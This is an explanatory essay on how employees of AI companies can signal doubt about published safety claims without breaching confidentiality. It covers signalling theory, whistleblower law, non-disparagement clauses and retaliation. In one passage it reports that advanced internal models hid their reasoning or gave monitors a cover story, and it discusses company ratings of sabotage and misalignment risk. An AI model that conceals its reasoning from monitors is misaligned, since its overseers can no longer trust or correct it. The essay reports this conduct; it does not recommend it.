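# How AI company staff can signal doubts about safety claims without disclosing secrets

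## Private doubt, public safety claims and the difference between a signal and a disclosure

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own judgements of how dangerous those models are. These judgements appear in system cards, which companies release with a new model to describe how it performed in tests, in risk reports, where a company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level, and in testimony to legislators. A safety claim is a statement in any of these places that a model's risk is acceptable. Much of the evidence behind such claims is confidential, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

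*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The sources may not all share the doubts they described, and readers cannot tell how many employees "many" is. The public therefore learned of the doubt, but with little information that would help a board member or a regulator to weigh it.

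### Who can judge a safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains typical safety claims. It covered all the company's models, including those run only internally, and their safeguards, whereas a system card deals mainly with one new model. The company rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk from sabotage by its own models, and from their help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, "very low but not negligible". It rated help with novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Because these ratings are phrases rather than probabilities, two employees could differ tenfold in their estimates of a risk and both accept "very low".

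Companies also revise their risk ratings. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters over eleven months. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the new misalignment rating, so the change does not prove that the February rating was wrong when it was published. Still, it would have been useful in February to hear from any employee who expected the change.

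The people best placed to judge a safety claim are those who have read the material withheld from the public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft each risk report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then approve the report and send it, with the criticism, to the board. At least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with very few redactions. Anthropic similarly showed the redacted passages of its pilot report to an internal stress-testing team, to technical staff more broadly and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, 2025). So a few hundred people at one company can compare the published conclusion with the full argument for it, but very few of them had any say in approving it.

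METR's experience shows why outsiders want to know what staff believe. Anthropic had based its February rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had misread the threshold or changed their minds, and reported that no participant believed the model met it. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review (2026) that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes, as Anthropic did, that the risk was very low, but METR relied on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model, and found the company's evidence inadequate.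 METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

METR also doubts that staff are well calibrated when they estimate AI's effect on their own work. Insiders' beliefs are evidence about a safety claim, but they do not settle it.

### A doubt without the grounds for it

Suppose a company publicly claims that catastrophic risk from a new model is very low. An engineer there has read the unpublished evidence behind the claim and thinks the risk is far higher. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, owns shares in the company, and may be wrong.

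She could describe the test that went badly, the passage missing from the public version, or a colleague's written objection. That would be a disclosure, which means passing on non-public facts, documents or data. Or she could give a signal of doubt, which means letting others know that she finds the claim less credible than the company says, without revealing her reasons.

In practice, people mix signals with disclosures. Mills's sources passed on doubt when they described employees' fears about release, but they also disclosed test findings when they said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a cover story. Even a signal without details can reveal information. Expressing doubt about an unannounced model shows that it exists, and expressing doubt about one paragraph of a risk report points competitors to the paragraph they should study.

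Neither a signal nor a disclosure is necessarily a leak. A leak is a disclosure made without permission, usually to the press or the public. Anthropic, by contrast, willingly gave METR unpublished material under a nondisclosure agreement. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it. It normally rests on facts, and the law protects some of these reports from retaliation, depending on their content, their recipient and what the reporter believed. An engineer who says only that she does not believe a safety claim has not alleged an offence or supplied any evidence. Internal complaint systems may not cover her doubt either. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its scaling policy, but a wrong conclusion is not obviously a breach if the company followed the required procedure.

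Four channels might carry her doubt:

- In an anonymous survey, staff answer the same question about the safety claim and the organiser publishes only the totals. Outsiders learn how common doubt is, without learning who holds it or why.
- In internal betting, employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a serious safety incident before a set date. The price can be read as a probability, and an engineer who thinks it too low can buy.
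- With an escrowed statement, she deposits a written doubt with a third party, who releases it only when a condition set in advance comes true. The condition might be that four colleagues deposit similar statements.
- A regulator hotline takes her report straight to a government body, under her name or anonymously. Callers usually bring facts, which makes it the channel closest to whistleblowing.

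### The demand for a right to warn

The call for such channels dates from 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies know far more than the public about the limits of their systems and safeguards, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to share what they know. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Whistleblower law gave little help because it centred on illegal acts, and nobody had yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked companies to commit to four things:

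1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay or shares;
2. to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

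The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at one of the companies, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. The other four, all current OpenAI employees, signed as "Anonymous", so readers had to trust the named signatories that these four existed.

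In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of those named, sorts the four requests by the kind of information each would let staff share. He ties the ban on non-disparagement terms to public information and personal opinion, the category that includes signals of doubt. The other three requests concern confidential information, so they are about disclosure. Saunders also describes a way to turn a disclosure into a signal. Staff would confide in an independent body, which would then tell the public that it had received several concerns, could not share the details, and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a given issue.

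### How much a doubt is worth

Confidentiality keeps the engineer from sharing her most persuasive evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic theory of direct communication into two kinds. In models of verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. In models of cheap talk, the speaker can lie without penalty and the listener cannot check anything. Sharing a page from the company's files would be close to verifiable disclosure, while disputing the safety claim in an unsigned note is cheap talk.

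Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different outcome. In equilibrium, the sender reports only the range in which the true value lies, and the message becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences converge. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that full revelation is possible when interests coincide, and that messages carry no information when interests are directly opposed. The engineer is in the sender's position. If executives think she wants more caution than they do, they will expect her to write 30% when she believes 10%, and will discount her figure. She then gains nothing by being exact, and the executives learn roughly whether she is worried. A regulator whose aims are closer to hers could learn more from the same note.

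A message can also be believable because it is costly to send, but only if the cost differs between senders. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that a signal separates good candidates from others only if it costs the good ones less. In his example, an employer can't directly tell which workers are more productive, and pays 2 to those it believes are and 1 to the rest. Education of level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone whose education reaches a threshold y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the education if 1 > 2 − y\*, and more productive workers will if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 meets both conditions and separates the two groups perfectly.

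A signal of doubt therefore has to carry a smaller expected loss for people who really hold the doubt. A bet on a safety incident does this, because a person who thinks the incident likely expects to lose less on the bet, or even to gain. Resignation does it less clearly. The lost salary is the same whether or not the doubt is sincere, so the difference has to come from what Spence calls psychic costs, here the strain of staying at a company one believes to be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory of the 2024 letter, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement terms, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, which makes his doubts hard to dismiss as idle talk. But Spence's model also shows that costly signals can be very wasteful. With equal numbers in each group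 and no signalling, everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than the productive workers keep after paying for their education. Most staff will say nothing if they have to ruin themselves to be believed.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. The figures here are invented to show the mechanism. A decision-maker, meaning anyone who can change what happens to the model, gives 10% to the claim being unsound. She knows that a verified insider voices doubt 60% of the time when such a claim is unsound and 20% of the time when it is sound. The insider voices doubt, and the probability becomes

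0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

The size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is 60/20 = 3 because doubt is three times as likely if the claim is unsound. This moves the odds that the claim is unsound from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. An unverified message might come from a rival, a prankster or someone with a grudge, who would send it whether or not the claim was sound. If its ratio is only 1.2, the odds move from 1:9 to 1.2:9 and the probability rises to about 12%. A decision-maker who orders another round of testing at 20% would order it in the first case but not in the second.

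Silence is also evidence if staff are free to speak. In the same example, an insider's silence lowers the probability that the claim is unsound from 10% to about 5%. If fear makes insiders one-tenth as likely to speak, they voice doubt 6% of the time when the claim is unsound and 2% when it is sound. A doubt still raises the probability to 25%, but doubts are rare, and silence lowers it only to 9.6%. An executive who then points out that nobody objected is giving almost no evidence that the claim is sound.

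The effects of several engineers' doubts can be multiplied only if the doubts are independent once we know whether the claim is sound. In that case, if each doubt triples the odds that the claim is unsound, two doubting engineers would bring the probability to 50% and three to 75%. Colleagues who have read the same report do not meet this condition. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that extra jurors reduce mistakes in interpreting the evidence but cannot correct evidence that is itself misleading. The reliability of a jury of any size therefore cannot exceed the chance that the evidence points the right way.

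In the engineer's case, suppose the unpublished evidence looks bad in five out of seven cases where the claim is unsound and in one out of seven where it is sound. Each reader of that evidence voices doubt 80% of the time when it looks bad and 10% of the time when it does not. One reader's doubt then has the 60% and 20% rates used above, and again gives a 25% probability that the claim is unsound. A second doubter raises the probability to 34%, not 50%, and more doubters cannot raise it above 36%. To go higher, the decision-maker needs someone with different evidence, such as an employee who ran a test that the report left out, or an outside evaluator with its own results.

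### Five tests for a channel

The same five tests apply to every channel:

- Identity protection. An anonymous sender is only as safe as her anonymity set, the group of people any one of whom could have sent the message. If the engineer shows that she knows a redacted passage, the set shrinks from the whole staff to those who received the full text.
- Verification of the sender. The receiver needs to know that the doubt comes from an insider who has read the evidence, which in the example is the difference between 25% and 12%. Each detail that proves this also narrows the anonymity set.
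- Secrets exposed. A channel may carry a bare yes or no, or it may invite facts that the engineer has promised to keep, and the third party who handles them may not keep them either.
- Cost to the sender. Some cost can make a doubt believable, but a high one leaves the channel unused.
- Whether someone able to act receives it. Executives, directors, outside evaluators, regulators and legislators can all change what happens to a model. Saunders gives a telephone line to a single board member as an example of a bad design, because that one person can both work out who is calling and keep the concern quiet.

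## When an expressed doubt breaches a confidentiality duty

The engineer who doubts her company's safety claim may hope to stay out of legal trouble by sticking to her opinion. An opinion is not a disclosure, she reasons, so she may state it freely. The argument needs four premises:

1. Her confidentiality duties cover only non-public information.
2. A statement of doubt conveys no non-public information.
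3. No other duty limits her criticism of the company.
4. A statement that breaches no duty brings no penalty.

Only the first is close to true, and even that depends on the wording of her contract.

### What she has promised and what the law adds

A staff member's main obligation is the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining. Such agreements usually cover anything she learns at work that the company has not published, and they continue after she leaves. They do not stop her from discussing public documents. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong in 2024, one commenter had signed at least three such agreements with OpenAI and thought them reasonable, because they leave people free to discuss what they learned from other sources. Others replied that people who sign are so unsure what they can legally say that they share almost nothing about the company.

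If the agreement also covers internal analyses, as some do, the engineer could give her own view but could not repeat her team's recorded conclusion that the model is unsafe. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later led research at METR, reads the duty more strictly. In a comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she said that confidentiality agreements would prohibit any criticism based on something a person observed inside a company. On that reading, the engineer may criticize the published argument for the safety claim but may not voice a doubt that comes from the redacted pages.

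Trade-secret law covers less information than most contracts do. In US federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. A training method can easily qualify. A bad test result might, if it would save a rival from repeating a failed approach, but a result that is merely embarrassing has no such value. The owner can sue over an unauthorised disclosure. Theft of a trade secret is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison under section 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Few public warnings would meet the definition of this crime, because prosecutors must show that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner.

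The engineer also owes the company a duty of loyalty while she works there. She may not work against its interests in matters connected with her job, or use its confidential information for other people's purposes. If she tells a journalist that she doubts a system card, the company could argue that she has breached this duty, even if she reveals no secret.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, including opinion, even when it contains nothing confidential. In an example quoted by Whistleblower Network News, Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's clause, said a former employee might break it by telling a friend that the company's latest public research paper was low-quality. Telling the friend that a system card is too optimistic might break it in the same way.

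The last premise fails because American employers can generally dismiss staff at will. Unless a statute protects her statement, the engineer can lose her job over an opinion she had the right to express. Barnes also described pressures that don't depend on a contract, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

### How a bare probability reveals a test result

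A doubt can convey non-public information even when it contains no facts, because listeners can reason backwards from the opinion to the evidence behind it. On the earlier invented figures, the unpublished evidence looks bad in 20% of all cases, and an engineer who has read it voices doubt 80% of the time if it looks bad and 10% of the time if it does not. Once she speaks, the probability that it looks bad becomes

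0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 67%.

The same remark raises the probability that the claim is unsound only from 10% to 25%, so she has revealed more about the confidential file than about the danger.

An employee who expresses a doubt cannot fully avoid revealing something about the confidential evidence behind it. Decision-makers learn from her opinion because it depends on evidence they have not seen, so a doubt that revealed nothing about that evidence would be of little use to them. The exception is a doubt based on public material, such as a gap in the published reasoning, which she can point out directly.

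Exact numbers reveal more, particularly when they change. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious incident at 5% on Monday and 30% on Friday. The odds have risen from 5:95 to 30:70, a factor of about eight. Anyone who trusts her to follow Bayes' rule can conclude that what she learned that week was about eight times as likely if an incident is coming as if it is not. If they also know that a sabotage test finished on Wednesday, they can make a good guess at its result.

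American defamation law offers a partial guide to whether a court would hold a speaker responsible for what listeners infer. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions as a class from defamation claims, because a remark phrased as opinion can imply facts that the speaker knows and the audience does not. A company could likewise argue that an expressed doubt implies facts about a confidential test, especially if the contract forbids indirect disclosure. It would still have to prove what the remark implied, which is much harder when the doubt is vague.

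### Five statements, from least to most exposed

These grades assume that the speaker is bound by an ordinary confidentiality agreement but not by a non-disparagement clause, and that no statute protects them. They are based on the duties above, not on decided cases.

1. "I am less confident than the system card." Low exposure. She compares her view with a public document and gives no reason, and she could have formed the view from the published text alone. The exposure rises if only a handful of people have seen the withheld evidence and listeners know she is one of them. A non-disparagement clause would make this statement a likely breach.

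2. Declining to sign a risk report. Low exposure, as long as the refusal stays among colleagues with access to the report. The larger danger is to her job, because her employer may treat the refusal as insubordination. If she tells outsiders that she declined, she reveals part of a confidential approval process. If the company normally publishes the names of those who signed, her absence from the list signals doubt without a word from her.

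3. "I cannot comment on that model." Low exposure for a released model and moderate for an unannounced one, since the reply suggests that the model exists. It is also revealing if she comments freely on every other model. She can avoid both problems by always giving the same reply, including about models that exist only in rumour.

4. "I put the chance of a serious incident by March at 30%." Moderate exposure. The number allows the kind of calculation shown above, and the date may point to an unannounced launch. A series of such forecasts is riskier than a single one. If investors could profit from the forecast, the rules on trading with confidential information may matter too.

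5. "I stopped believing the system card after the second sabotage test." High exposure if the company has not published that test. The sentence reveals that the test took place and strongly suggests that it went badly, so it is a disclosure in the form of an opinion. It also gives investigators a short list of suspects. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news articles with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had had access to the information. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.) If the test is already public, the exposure falls to that of the first example.

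### Where statute overrides a secrecy contract

Several laws limit what a company can forbid by contract. Most of them protect people who report facts to an authority, and they give much less protection to someone who tells the public only that she has doubts.

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives immunity under federal and state trade-secret law to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal, and it extends to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice.

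The immunity does not apply if a model is dangerous but nobody has broken the law. It also does not cover a report to METR or a newspaper. It expressly protects AI company staff only from trade-secret claims, not from claims for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract against a genuine report of crime.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, in order to stop such communication. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for exit agreements in which staff gave up their right to whistleblower awards. An engineer who thought her company had misled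 investors about safety could rely on the rule, but it would not cover reporting a danger that the company had described to them honestly.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. Researchers who jointly protest against rules that stop them discussing hazards at work may qualify. Criticism of a product on behalf of the public is less likely to be protected. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Act also excludes supervisors, a category that includes anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. Many of the senior staff who see an unredacted risk report lead teams, so they may have no rights under section 7.

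California Labor Code section 232.5 bars employers from making staff promise not to discuss working conditions, but it does not let staff reveal trade secrets or proprietary information. Section 1102.5 bars any rule or policy that stops an employee from reporting a suspected legal violation to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. The federal immunity is useful to Californian staff because section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets. The state's newer AI law, SB 53, extends similar protection to certain warnings of catastrophic risk.

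British law goes further in protecting warnings about danger. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void in so far as it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern a likely danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. But it must convey information, and in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) the Court of Appeal required enough factual content and specificity to show the kind of failure alleged. "I don't believe the risk report" would probably fall short. The statute is therefore less likely to protect an engineer who leaves facts out of her warning to keep them confidential.

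The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) has the firmest rule on waivers, as Article 24 prevents any agreement, policy or condition of employment from removing the rights the Directive grants. Under Article 21, a person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not breach a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the information was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law in the fields the Directive covers. The conditions for going public are stricter. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises them: an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence.

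No US federal law yet does the same for AI staff specifically. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop any contract from waiving the rights it creates. Those rights would cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" made to the government or inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups.

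### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

For years OpenAI used a non-disparagement clause far broader than it needed to protect secrets. From at least 2017 it asked departing staff to sign a general release. The terms quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lasted for life and barred signatories from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Signatories also agreed to keep the terms secret and accepted liability for all damages if they broke their promises. In later years, staff who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested.

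Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. On 11 May he wrote in the discussion simeon_c had started that the equity he was giving up came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. The amount at risk was nearly $2 million. He wrote that he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so his refusal did not free him to reveal what he knew.

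*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public in Vox on 17 May. Piper recalled in a later interview that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The day after publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the apology quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote of the cancellation provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

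A second Vox report cast doubt on that by including company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back equity. The company had also given some departing employees seven days to sign, although the original contract allowed sixty, and had threatened to exclude people who didn't sign from future share sales. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked in 2025 to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that one of them declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's practices. Altman's account might still fit the documents if he signed them without reading them, but then the terms had passed through the company's leadership without anyone stopping them.

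On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and to release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, therefore stayed in force.

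OpenAI told some former staff that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. It emailed others a release from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One person who received such an email noticed that the agreement still forbade him to reveal that the clause had ever existed, so he had to ask the company for permission to say he had been released.

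Because of that secrecy, anyone who took a former employee's silence for approval of OpenAI's safety record had no way of knowing that a contract might explain it. Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. Their list included people who by then worked on AI policy and safety evaluations, some at government institutes. In the post, they asked former staff who were free of the terms to say so publicly, so that the silence of the rest would become more informative. They took the idea from warrant canaries, which are statements that a company has never received a secret government demand for data. The company removes the statement if it receives one.

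It is less clear how much criticism the clause itself suppressed. Barnes, who had signed it, wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions and that she had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, though she did want a reputation for keeping her agreements. Lawyers had since told her the release as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable. Bullock and Arnold think a company might lose if it sued a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet.

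In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, their letter alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. Rule 21F-17 targets those practices. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements the same month. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint.

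### Present terms at the large companies

OpenAI's current policy, dated January 2026, lets staff report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. It treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. The policy protects outside reports only when they go to public authorities, so an engineer who gives a journalist only an opinion has to rely on the wording of her own contract.

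Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them on 1 June. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce existing terms against people who raised safety concerns. Like OpenAI, it kept mutual agreements. In its scaling policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that no future non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause existed. That promise covers signals of doubt as well as reports to regulators.

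The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety, including whether they state publicly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports scores on this measure of 10 out of 10 for Anthropic, 7 each for OpenAI and Google, and 0 for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which had published no such assurance. The scores are based on public statements, not an inspection of every contract, so they do not prove whether a company uses these clauses.

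Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but faults the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, to stop promoting her memoir about the company because her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. Her book was not about AI safety, but any Meta researcher with a similar clause has reason to take the order seriously.

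### The companies' case for secrecy

Security is a much stronger reason to keep details confidential than to keep a bare doubt confidential. A description of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it, and information about training methods could help a hostile state copy a model. Anthropic cites its training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of what it redacts from risk reports. An attacker gains very little from hearing that an engineer finds a report too optimistic, and somewhat more from hearing which safeguard she distrusts.

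Companies also fear losing secrets to competitors. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law might let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a rival, so they would limit who may receive a protected report. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper supporting the federal bill, describes that approach, under which staff could give trade secrets to oversight bodies without violating their contracts but could not publish them. The risk to trade secrets doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, because confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law already cover technical secrets. The clause mainly adds a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets.

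The need for candid internal debate is harder to dismiss, because researchers may write less frankly about a model's faults if they expect a colleague to quote them in public. OpenAI also advises its staff that safety concerns often need a lot of context to resolve, and that disagreeing with a decision does not by itself mean something has gone wrong. These are good reasons to keep drafts and names confidential, but weaker reasons to hide how much disagreement remained when the company published its conclusion. If that is hidden, outsiders see a single confident rating and cannot tell whether the staff who read the evidence agreed with it.

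Secrecy also makes doubts easier to dismiss. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges that accompanied the 2024 right-to-warn letter thin, and noted that the signatories' agreements might explain why. A company can then say its critics have offered no specifics, even though its own contracts forbid them to give any.

Barnes favoured an arrangement she credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A company would mark some public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions for the company to display beside them. She thought this would especially suit promises to pause development at a given capability level. Readers would learn that some insiders disputed a statement without seeing drafts or internal arguments. The inference problem would remain, because each caveat attaches to a specific promise.

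## Retaliation, and which laws protect a warning that alleges no violation

Retaliation is any punishment for raising a concern. Dismissal is the most visible kind, but an employer can also demote an engineer, take her off a project, cut her access to test results or warn other companies against hiring her.

Employment at will leaves her open to all of these, and she may not be alleging that anyone broke the law. She is therefore protected only if one of the few laws that protect warnings of danger applies to her and she gave the warning to a recipient that law lists.

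### How often employers retaliate

The best figures on retaliation come from workplaces other than AI companies, and they vary widely. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal staff. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others knew they were the source said they had faced reprisals or threats. A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants for *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), and 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it.

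Private-sector figures are higher and vary more. Among US employees who had reported misconduct, the share who said they suffered retaliation rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020, according to surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit. Retaliation is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years, so changes in the survey or in who answered it probably explain part of the rise. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties sharply changed. Those cases were serious and public, so the figure is a poor guide to how often employees face retaliation for raising a concern privately with a manager.

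All these numbers come from employees' own accounts of how they were treated. Some will have blamed retaliation for a decision that had other causes. Workplace surveys also miss people who have left, including those who were forced out. None of the studies looks separately at people who voiced a doubt without alleging wrongdoing, so the engineer cannot use these numbers to estimate her own risk.

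Legal protection has often done little for people who suffer retaliation. Moberly (2007) examined the first three years of decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects staff who report fraud at listed companies, in *Unfulfilled Expectations*. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to its judges. Some claims were surely weak, and the figures leave out settlements, but Moberly found that officials read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof.

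### What an employee has to prove

Many federal whistleblower laws follow a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in May 2025, borrows that procedure, including its burdens of proof. An employee has to establish four things:

1. She did something the law protects, such as reporting a danger to a regulator.
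2. Her employer knew or suspected that she had done it.
3. The employer took action against her.
4. Her protected act contributed to that action.

The law protects an engineer who warns of a dangerous model only if she believed what she reported and someone with her training and information could have believed it too. She keeps that protection even if later tests show that the model is safe.

Her report also does not have to be the main reason for the punishment. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. California's AI law, SB 53, divides the burden of proof the same way.

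This favours the employee in principle, but the employer can still win if she gave it another reason to dismiss her. Suppose the engineer emailed a test file to her private account a week before she complained. The company has a strong defence if it can show that it dismisses everyone who does that, but a much weaker one if it only warned two colleagues who did the same. She would need the company's records to find out about those colleagues, and she normally gets them only after she has sued.

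### When the employer only suspects her

An employer that doesn't know who sent an anonymous warning cannot easily punish the sender. But if the employer guesses who it was and retaliates, the sender may struggle to prove that the employer suspected them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator receives an unsigned report containing a detail that only 20 employees knew. If the company has no other clue, each of them has a 5% chance of being the source. The company then decides that the source must be one of the four who had criticised the model in meetings, which raises the chance for each of those four to 25%. If the engineer is one of them, the company can dismiss her on that suspicion and give a different reason. To win in court, she has to show that the company more likely than not suspected her and that this contributed to her dismissal. She also has to say that she sent the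 report, which ends her anonymity before she knows whether she will win.

A company's search for the source of a warning may produce the evidence an employee needs to prove that it suspected her. This evidence can include interview notes, access logs and requests to inspect a phone. Timing helps too, but in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) the Supreme Court accepted that an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the retaliation came very soon after the employer learned what she had done.

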